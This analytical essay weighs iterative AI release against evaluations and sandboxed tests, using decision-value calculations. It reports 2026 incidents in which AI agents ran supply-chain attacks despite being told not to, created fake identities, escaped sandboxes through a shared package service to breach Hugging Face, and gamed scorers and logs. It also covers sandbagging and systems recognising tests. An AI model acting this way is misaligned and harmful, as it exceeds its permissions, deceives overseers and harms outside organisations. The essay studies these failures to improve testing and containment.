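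How good a test must be to replace a release depends on whether the release can be reversed. At d = 0.3, a reversible release is worth 0.43 in total, and waiting for a test is worth more only if the test catches at least 75 per cent of dangerous technologies. If the release is irreversible, the planner would rather abstain than learn by releasing, and a test is worth waiting for even if it catches only 23 per cent. The weakness of today's evaluations is therefore a much better argument for releasing a system that people can withdraw than for releasing one they can't.

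Neither model includes a shared catastrophe. In Gans's model, the damage in each period is limited. Acemoglu and Lensman model damage as coming only from sectors that use the new technology, so an economy that hasn't switched suffers none. They also note that early adoption might increase the risk or help people learn, and leave both possibilities to future work. If a single use could permanently harm everyone, there might be no clear evidence of the danger until the catastrophe happened.

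### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes the race to build AI far beyond human ability, has long made this argument about AI. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons he expects AGI to be lethal, he writes that developers must get alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals they intend, right on the "first critical try". A try is critical when the system could kill everyone if its goals were wrong.

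Developers can experiment freely with systems that are too weak to kill everyone. But they can't correct a dangerous system with the wrong goals after running it, because nobody would be left to do so. Any method they use on the first dangerous system must therefore come from experience with safer ones and work in conditions where nobody has tested it. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn a great deal beforehand, but he doubts that they will learn enough.

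Carlsmith (2024) is more hopeful, pointing out in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that developers can still learn from failures that don't end in catastrophe, such as when they catch an AI system trying to take over. People sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by working first in safer settings that closely enough resemble the dangerous one. Carlsmith recognises that the worry about AI is that no such settings may exist.

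In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) replies to critics who, he says, take him to be claiming that experiments teach nothing. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) His example is the Mars Observer, a space probe that NASA lost in 1993. Its engineers knew the relevant physics, had experience with earlier probes and could test equipment on Earth. The best explanation for the loss is that fuel vapours leaked and built up during eleven months of weightlessness, then exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers' knowledge had helped them, but it wasn't enough, as no test on the ground had reproduced those conditions.

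In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability*, one reader observes that both sides accept that there is a first critical try and that earlier experiments provide some evidence about it. They disagree about how much of that evidence carries over to dangerous systems, and the reader adds that the essay offers nothing that would settle this. The criticism seems fair, since the essay's space probe example shows that careful people can fail on a first try but not how likely AI developers are to fail on theirs.

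### What must carry over from weaker systems

Iteration can be unsafe even when progress is continuous. A system only slightly more capable than the last may be the first that can do irreversible damage. Iteration can protect against that failure only if several things carry over from earlier systems.

Releasing AI systems can teach us how safe they are only if signs of danger appear early, in a form that people can survive. Yudkowsky thinks some problems will not appear this way, because a system has little reason to fake good behaviour until it is capable enough to deceive its developers successfully. Sam Marks, quoted in the same discussion, replies that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to respond.

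How much we can learn from harmless early releases depends on whether dangerous systems give warnings first. Suppose d is 20 per cent, and any dangerous line of systems has an even chance of giving a warning at each of four harmless early releases. If no warning appears, Bayes' rule lowers d to 1.5 per cent. If a dangerous line gives no warning until a system can cause harm, d stays at 20 per cent after the four releases. Someone who considered both possibilities equally likely before the releases would lower d to about 12 per cent.

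Further quiet releases would barely help this undecided person. No number of them would bring d below 11 per cent, because they can't rule out a danger that gives no warning. In Pitsuwan's example with permanent damage, the planner would refuse a trial at any d above 10.1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone could have good reason to refuse the next release even after a perfect record.

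Developers also need their repairs to keep working. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky warns that a problem that seems fixed may return in a more capable system. Suppose each small step in capability has a 95 per cent chance of leaving the existing safety methods intact, and developers can repair whatever breaks before taking the next step. If only the tenth step is dangerous, there is a 5 per cent chance that the safety methods will fail at that step. If developers take all ten steps in one jump, with no chance to make repairs, the chance that something has broken is about 40 per cent.

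This is the best argument for iteration, but it supports small steps. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases systems very often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's systems may differ too much from their predecessors. The long-running system of 2026 may be an example, since its persistence led to failures that earlier systems hadn't shown. Even small steps remain dangerous once a system can do irreversible harm. Five such steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of failure, carry a total risk of about 23 per cent.

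For a trial to show that a system is safe, the system's behaviour with little power must also predict what it will do with more. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to testing a future dictator by making him the mock dictator of a town. He knows that the townspeople are watching and can remove him, so his good conduct reveals little about what he would do with an army. Developers could try to convince an AI system that it had a real opportunity to seize power, but a system they can fool is less capable than the one they are worried about, and a fake opportunity differs from a real one.

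This objection is strongest for systems that can tell when they are being tested and have a reason to hide what they want. It applies less to failures caused by carelessness or misunderstanding, which a system has no reason to conceal. The failures of OpenAI's long-running system seem closer to this second kind, because it openly described what it was doing. Experience with such failures may carry over quite well, but it doesn't show whether a system that hides its intentions would behave the same way.

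Finally, people must still be able to correct a system when they find a problem. NASA built the Viking 1 lander so that engineers could repair its software from Earth. As Yudkowsky recounts, a 1982 update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. NASA permanently lost contact with the lander, so engineers could not undo the mistake. An AI system that could interfere with its own monitoring, or copy itself elsewhere, might also leave people unable to correct it.

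Correction also takes time. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which speaks only for its author, points out that "continuous" usually means that progress follows a predictable trend, not that it is slow. OpenAI expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and says the world after AGI will probably differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s. The response assumes that the whole change will happen in those few years, which OpenAI doesn't say, but the objection holds without that assumption. If a developer needs six months to understand a failure but releases a more powerful system after three, it will release that system before it has learned from the failure.

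The same response argues that a company building something it thinks could cause human extinction should have to show that it won't. It also rejects the idea that uncertainty obliges anyone to run the experiment, since people can reason from what they already know. Putting the burden of proof on the company seems right when a system might cause a shared catastrophe, because a mistaken release could not be undone, while a mistaken delay would deprive everyone of some benefits for a time. If the worst likely outcome is a flood of misleading articles, requiring proof of safety would often do more harm than good.

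### Limited use inside the company

There are intermediate steps between a laboratory test and a public release. A developer can let a small number of its own staff use a system for real work, monitor them closely and stop the trial if something goes wrong. OpenAI did this with its long-running system. The developer can then give access to a few trusted outsiders before widening it further. This approach is known as staged release, and governments could require it by law.

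Gans's model undervalues starting small because it assumes that people learn only in proportion to use. At 1 per cent of full use, they would have a 1 per cent chance of detecting a danger, which is nearly useless. But a company that records everything a system does may learn far more from a hundred closely watched users than from the next hundred thousand. Suppose that 1 per cent use, well monitored, has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the danger. At d = 0.3, with irreversible use, Gans's planner would otherwise abstain and get nothing. Starting small and expanding if all goes well is worth about 0.22.

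Limited use is best at showing how a system behaves during long, realistic tasks. It shows much less about what criminals might do with the system, or how schools, employers and voters would adapt to it. Wider use may be the only way to learn about some of the resulting harms. People could limit many of these harms by withdrawing the system or changing the rules, and Gans's argument for release is strongest in those cases.

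Limited use protects the public only if the developer can contain a failure. A system that could escape the developer's control, or persuade an employee to help it, might cause a catastrophe for everyone without being released. The first test that risked such a catastrophe would then happen inside the company, perhaps before anyone outside knew the system existed.

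## How much can evaluations and sandboxed tests reveal?

Before anyone uses an AI system for real work, its developer can study it in conditions where a failure would harm nobody outside the test. Such a test can't show everything that real use would, but it is worth running if its result could change the decision about release. Whether it could depends mostly on how many dangerous systems the test would catch.

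### Four kinds of contained test

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do. Testers give the system tasks whose answers they can check, such as finding the flaw in a piece of software, and count how many it solves. A benchmark is a standard set of such tasks that lets testers compare systems.

A simulated environment is an invented setting in which a system can act over many steps. For example, testers might build a fictional company's network inside an isolated test environment (a "sandbox") and tell the system to break in, to learn whether it can. They could also give it a different task and forbid break-ins, to learn whether it would break in anyway. Criminals could misuse a system that is able to break in, while a system that does so against instructions is a danger even to honest users.

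In red-teaming, people or other AI systems act as adversaries and look for ways to make the system misbehave. Unlike a fixed list of tasks, this lets them follow up any weakness they find. But a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. Red teams often miss flaws when they have little time or limited access to the system, and their results also depend on who is on the team and what instructions they get.

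A human trial measures how much a system helps a person do something. Testers randomly choose who may use the system, and they replace the dangerous task with a harmless one that takes similar skills. These trials are slow and expensive, but they show what people achieve with a system, which can be very different from what the system achieves on a written test.

### When is a test worth running?

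Suppose that releasing a system would produce a total benefit of 5, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the system is dangerous and would cause harm of 100. Releasing it untested has an expected value of 5 − 10 = −5, so a planner would abstain, for a payoff of 0.

Suppose a test flags 80 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test passes 20 of the dangerous ones and 810 of the safe ones, so a pass lowers d from 10 per cent to 20/830, or 2.4 per cent. Releasing a system that has passed is worth 5 − 2.4 = 2.6. Since 83 per cent of systems pass, testing first is worth 2.15 on average.

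If the test flags only 40 per cent of dangerous systems, 60 dangerous systems and 810 safe ones pass, and d after a pass is 6.9 per cent. Release would then be worth 5 − 6.9 = −1.9, so the planner abstains whatever the result. The test provides information about the system, but it has no value because it can't change the planner's decision. With these numbers, a test must flag at least 57 per cent of dangerous systems to have any value.

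| Test | d after a pass | Value of testing first |
|---|---|---|
| Flags 80% of dangerous systems | 2.4% | 2.15 |
| Flags 60% | 4.7% | 0.25 |
| Flags 40% | 6.9% | 0 |
| Two different tests that each flag 40% | 4.7% | 0.23 |
| Perfect, with no false alarms | 0% | 4.50 |

Two tests that are useless separately can be useful together if they miss different systems, but a second test that misses the same systems as the first adds nothing. This is a reason to combine, for example, a simulation with a human trial before running more simulations of the same kind.

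The planner in this example would abstain without a test, but a developer might not. If a developer would release any system that nobody had flagged, the 40 per cent test would reduce the average loss from 5 to 1.65 by stopping some dangerous releases. The same test would do harm if a pass persuaded a cautious developer to release a system that it would otherwise have held back.

A test has to be far better at catching dangerous systems when the possible harm is a shared catastrophe. If the harm in the example were 10,000 instead of 100, the test would have to flag 99.6 per cent of dangerous systems before a pass could justify release. To be 95 per cent confident that a test was that good, its designers would have to see it catch every one of about 740 systems already known to be dangerous, and nobody has such a collection.

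### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published results from simulations it had run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the system's public release. AISI gave Astra a security test that covered only certain software, to see whether it would stay within those bounds.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, was told not to run supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people build into their own products. It still completed one on software outside the test's scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier system, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, posted comments from fake accounts to dispute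 accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into shared software. The runs took place in a simulation that touched no live systems, unlike some other tests in 2026 that escaped containment.

AISI learned from this, without harming the public, that a system about to be released could commit a serious kind of misconduct and sometimes did. The comparison with the two earlier systems suggests that the problem was getting worse from one system to the next.

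The figure of 29.2 per cent is much less useful as a forecast. AISI ran the simulations without OpenAI's classifiers, the filters that are supposed to block this kind of activity in the public version. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have refused and prevented some of the attacks. But people do leave AI systems to work unattended, and the two earlier systems never asked for permission.

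Unclear instructions could explain only part of the result. AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, and Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks.

OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. Its safety overview of Astra reports that the system was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. The two findings could both be right, because a system may behave better in ordinary work and worse in the rarer situations where an attack would help it finish the job. An average over ordinary tasks would hide the second problem. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the software-security company Socket, points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings,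 although the longer system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) described them. Someone who read only the announcement would have had a better opinion of Astra than the evidence supported.

AISI concluded that information from earlier incidents is valuable to testers. This is a useful information spillover, because once an incident is public, anyone can simulate it to find out whether other systems would do the same thing, without repeating the harm. But such simulations only help with failures that have happened before. Help Net Security quotes AISI as calling the detection of new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question".

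### Beginners in a laboratory

Finding out whether AI systems help people do dangerous things requires a different sort of test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. As a stand-in for a dangerous virus, they used an adeno-associated virus, which laboratories use to carry genes into cells and which isn't known to cause disease.

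Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI systems of mid-2025, without the safety classifiers that might have blocked some answers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and staff gave them safety training but no technical guidance. The people judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

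Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded in either group that these results are only weak evidence that AI didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

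For an effect of that size, the trial is therefore like the test that flags 40 per cent of dangerous systems. Suppose someone initially thought AI was equally likely to double the odds of success or to have no effect. If the trial had the usual 5 per cent false-alarm rate, its result should lower their probability of a doubling only from 50 to 40 per cent.

Other measurements in the trial suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 per cent of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few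 people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. Still, it makes a very large benefit unlikely for these people and these systems.

The trial was partly a check on cheaper tests. AI systems had been outscoring experts on biology benchmarks, but they didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. When participants had to assemble pieces of DNA, the AI systems often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues think beginners may lack the knowledge to spot such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI system. A developer who relied on benchmarks alone would have overestimated how much these systems could help a beginner.

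This reassurance doesn't extend to later systems or to more capable people. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with materials supplied, and some tasks were simpler than the real thing, so the trial doesn't show that a beginner could manage a whole project alone. But 40 per cent of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work, and someone with more practice might have got more help from it. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst-case risk. They published in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and by then developers had released newer systems. When a human trial takes most of a year, the systems it tested will usually no longer be the most capable ones by the time the results appear.

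### When a system recognises the test

Evaluators who test a system's behaviour assume that it would act much the same outside the test. That assumption has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems now more often distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each. In experiments, some systems have also performed below their ability in evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging.

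Dangerous systems can ruin a good test even if only a modest share of them recognise it and behave well while it runs. In the earlier example, a test that flags 80 per cent of dangerous systems is worth 2.15. If a quarter of dangerous systems behaved this way, the test would flag only 60 per cent and be worth 0.25. If half did, it would flag 40 per cent and be worth nothing. Testers might not notice, because the share of all systems that passed would rise only from 83 to 87 per cent, which could equally mean that developers were making safer systems.

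When a system may know it is being tested, bad results are less affected than good ones. If it attacks simulated targets, people at least know that it can and that something can lead it to try. They can't be sure it would attack real ones, since it may have worked out that nothing was at stake. AISI named this as the main limitation of its Astra simulations. A system might behave better than usual if it suspects it is being watched, or worse if it thinks it is playing a game.

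Making a test look real is hard. In April 2026, AISI reported on a trial of OpenClaw, a publicly available AI agent, in an isolated test environment on AISI's own research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A system that can do this can probably also tell that it is being tested.

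Realistic tests seem to be possible. In a case study published in 2026, AISI tested whether four systems would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, and it found no confirmed case. According to a summary by Nexairi Mentis, the systems couldn't reliably distinguish these scenarios from real use. That makes the result more reassuring, but it applies to systems such as Claude Opus 4.5, and more capable ones may be better at recognizing tests.

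Developers can also look for signs in a system's written reasoning that it recognizes a test. OpenAI measures how often Astra's written reasoning refers to how it might be graded or monitored, and how often Astra acts on such thoughts in a way that undermines the test. In September 2026 OpenAI revised Astra's system card to make it clearer that it was counting only what the system had put into words. A system that took the test into account without writing this down would not appear in the figures. OpenAI accepts that developers need ways of checking a system that go beyond reading its reasoning.

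### Tests that the newest systems have outgrown

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of a well-protected company network, and predicted that no system released in 2026 would get through it (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). In December 2026, AISI reported that two systems had done so. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs it was able to finish, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

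Twelve successes out of twelve are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can usually defeat this network. They imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 per cent. But they can't show how much harder a network would have to be to stop it. AISI said the systems' abilities probably exceed what it had measured. A developer who wants to release a system usually needs to show that there is something it can't do, and a test the system passes every time provides no evidence of that.

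Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, ran into the same problem when its shorter tasks became too easy to show most of the difference between two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded every time in one set of short simulated network attacks, compared with 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In longer scenarios with many steps, Astra succeeded 59 per cent of the time and Sol 27 per cent.

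A time limit can make a system look weaker than it is. AISI found that evaluations usually cap the computing power a system may use, and that raising the cap changes both each system's measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. In Zero Energy, for example, a typical successful run by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours, so if AISI had stopped every run after 40 hours, it would have recorded more than half of the successful runs as failures.

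Success in a simulation doesn't guarantee success outside it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many differences between the simulated network, Zero Energy, and a real one. No security team was watching, some standard protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation, and AISI had removed the AI systems' own safeguards. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* adds that a set-up error gave the systems more access at the start than AISI had intended. An earlier AISI network was also unrealistic because AISI didn't penalize systems for setting off security alerts.

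For these reasons, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The test therefore underestimates the danger to some organisations and overestimates it for others, and AISI can't correct for this without testing more kinds of network.

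### How to count cheating

In a typical AISI hacking task, the system has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking through a series of defences. The rules restrict which methods it may use, because the task is meant to measure a particular skill. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

The effect of cheating on a system's score depends on how the testers count it. Suppose a system finds the hidden string in 60 tasks out of 100, but breaks the rules in 20 of those. Its score is 60 per cent if cheating counts as success and 40 per cent if it counts as failure. If the testers discard those 20 tasks, the score is 50 per cent. A system could easily be above a developer's limit for release with a score of 60 per cent and below it with a score of 40.

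None of these is right for every purpose. Criminals don't follow rules, so if the forbidden method would also work on a real network, counting it as a failure understates the danger. If the system merely found the answer in a file the testers had left accessible, the result doesn't measure its skill at breaking into networks. But it suggests that the system will ignore rules that get in its way, which may be the more important finding. Testers should therefore publish the number of rule-breaking runs separately and describe what the system did in them.

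Evaluators also have to notice when a system cheats. AISI has people review the records of its published capability evaluations, and says that, as far as it knows, no system got away with cheating in those results, though it can't rule out cheating that its reviewers missed. Their job is getting harder, since a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy lasted more than 15 hours and used 73 million tokens (the word fragments that such systems read and write).

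Ordinary mistakes can also distort scores. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's published results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had set up the test incorrectly. Such errors are easier to catch when someone outside the company can repeat the test.

### Harms that appear only in wide use

Some failures are so rare that a test of ordinary size would probably miss them. If a system gave disastrous advice once in 100,000 conversations, 10,000 test conversations would have less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. If people had a million conversations with the system each day, about ten a day would go badly wrong. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure. Computers can generate that many, but the result is useful only if the generated conversations resemble those people will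 really have.

Evaluations and sandboxed tests may not reveal every harm. Bengio and colleagues describe a medical study in which systems that did well on benchmarks still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. They also cite researchers who trained systems to sound warm and empathetic. The training made the systems 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as supporting a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores hardly changed. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms come to light only after release. But the researchers in the second study found those errors by testing for them, which suggests that a better-chosen contained test can sometimes reveal what a standard one misses.

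Gans's point about harms that depend on how people adapt to a system is harder to avoid. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes a system's immediate output from the longer-term effects of using it. For example, a benchmark can't show whether office workers will stop checking a system's answers after a few months. A test of a single system also wouldn't show what happens when hospitals, banks and schools all depend on it and the same fault affects them at once.

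Schwartz and colleagues recommend field tests, in which people use a system in its normal setting while researchers watch. One version is limited use inside a company, which is how OpenAI found the failures of its long-running system. A field test can reveal over-reliance, confusion and other problems that build up as people use a system, and if the test is small, those who run it can usually stop it in time. But the participants are real people doing real work, so the test is only partly contained.

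## Are the tests themselves safe?

In the first seven months of 2026, AI systems under test attacked real organisations in several incidents. The earlier calculation of what a test is worth was based on the assumption that a dangerous system does no harm while people study it, and testers can no longer take this for granted. Some incidents happened in tests that the testers believed were cut off from the internet. Others happened in a test that deliberately allowed live access and so had less containment.

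### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research system it never intended to release could hack. Both worked on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require exploiting software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the systems' full ability, and it ran the tests in isolated environments without direct internet access, according to its technical report on the incident.

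The environments shared one internal service, which supplied software packages. The agents (copies of a system, each working on its own task) used this service to leave messages for one another, then exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. There they found login details that other people had accidentally made public. Looking for the answers to the test, they used these details between 11 and 13 July to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

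The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They used an account at a second company to store what they had taken, and broke into an application belonging to a third company's customer. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and made it public on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Three days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about something else the agents had done inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, when investigators found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files.

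OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, they discovered agents had taken control of the package service. They shut it down, blocked the flaws they knew about and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

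Two outside organisations, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, also investigated. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with the logs. The investigation is a valuable check on OpenAI's account, but the investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices, and the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

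### Claude and the open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that its Claude systems had broken into three organisations. In a fuller assessment that September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. It then extended the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

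All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by Irregular, the testing company whose work on Astra came up earlier. Claude had to find a secret hidden in a fictional company's network, and its instructions said it had no internet access. It actually did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, so it never had to break out of the test environment.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the package registry's security tools removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get into the company's database. An unreleased research system scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once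 it concluded that the target was real.

When Anthropic first published its findings, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so other incidents may have gone undetected. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic's initial scan missed a case.

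In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in Claude, which had apparently believed that everything it met was part of the exercise. By September, the company had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research system had stopped in the original incident, but it usually carried on when restarted, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 did respond to clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and went ahead much less often.

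### Tests with live access

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven AI systems tried to break into simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the systems internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker could, and it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, the systems took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

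In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, although a few actions had limited effects and some attempts came close to succeeding. The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped every run within an hour.

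Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how often this would happen again, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

The agents did not escape from AISI's sandbox or attack its other systems. But they had live access, so the test was only partly contained from the start, and AISI was accepting a risk to outsiders much as a company does in a small release. Its later simulations of GPT-6 Astra suggest that testers who know what to look for can sometimes test without live access.

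### What a break-out costs

In the earlier example, releasing a dangerous system does harm of 100, one system in ten is dangerous, and a test that flags 80 per cent of dangerous systems is worth 2.15. If a dangerous system also has a 5 per cent chance of breaking out during the test and doing the full harm, the test adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5, which reduces its value to 1.65. At a break-out chance of 21.5 per cent the test is worth nothing, and above that the planner would do better to abandon the system untested.

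The table also shows a perfect test of a technology that could cause a shared catastrophe, with harm of 10,000.

| Chance that a dangerous system breaks out | Value of the 80% test, harm of 100 | Value of a perfect test, harm of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.15 | 4.50 |
| 0.1% | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| 0.45% | 2.11 | 0 |
| 5% | 1.65 | Not worth running |
| 21.5% | 0 | Not worth running |

A useful test can still be worth running with quite leaky containment if the worst outcome is something like the break-in at Hugging Face. But if the worst outcome is a shared catastrophe, even a perfect test does more harm than good once the chance of a break-out exceeds about 1 in 220.

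These chances are for a whole test, which may include hundreds of runs. To keep the total below 5 per cent over 122 runs, testers must keep the chance in each run below about 1 in 2,400. That figure assumes the runs are independent, but OpenAI's agents shared what they had learned, so one agent's success made the next one's more likely.

Tighter containment can also make a test less informative. Suppose sealing the environment made it so artificial that more of the dangerous systems recognised the test, and it flagged only 60 per cent of them. The test would then be worth 0.25 even if nothing could escape, much less than the 1.65 from the realistic test with a 5 per cent chance of a break-out. A tester who worries only about leaks could therefore choose the worse test when the possible harm is modest. With harm of 10,000, neither test could justify a release, so there would be no benefit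 to offset the harm from a leak.

Developers also have too little reason to pay for good containment. In the example with harm of 100, reducing the chance of a break-out from 5 to 1 per cent saves 0.4 in total, but a developer that bears a tenth of the harm saves only 0.04. The same damage spillover leads developers to release too soon. OpenAI was running a test for its own purposes when it harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

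### Bad practice or growing ability?

Much of what went wrong was avoidable. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no system has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of all tasks but 93 per cent of those OpenAI's agents discussed on the message board. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. Anthropic's instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits.

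Clear instructions seem to help a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its systems the instructions and surrounding software from its public coding product, and the systems compromised computers outside the test's scope less than 1 per cent as often as before. OpenAI made this estimate itself, knowing what had gone wrong, and the result might not hold for an unfamiliar kind of test.

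Careless training may also have contributed. OpenAI found that its research system had sometimes earned rewards in training by probing its surroundings for tools it wasn't supposed to use, and did so more often as training continued. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test of this explanation. Researchers trained a system on 80 exercises in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, it then tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' computers. Anthropic's public systems did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations.

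But mistakes matter more as systems become more capable. A shared package service is fairly safe until a system under test can find a flaw in it that its makers don't know about. OpenAI's agents found such flaws more than once, even after staff had fixed the ones they knew about. Anthropic's systems used only basic techniques, over a connection that someone had left open. Better practice would probably have prevented the Anthropic incidents. At OpenAI, it might have stopped the agents sooner, but the company would still have had to contain systems that could find new ways out.

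OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how, in the autumn, after moving its most advanced systems into offline environments, the company used its strongest systems to attack the new barriers. They escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet, and OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

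More capable systems aren't always more likely to do harm. When Anthropic re-created the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer systems, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. Before doing so, the newer systems always correctly stated that their surroundings were simulated, so it's hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

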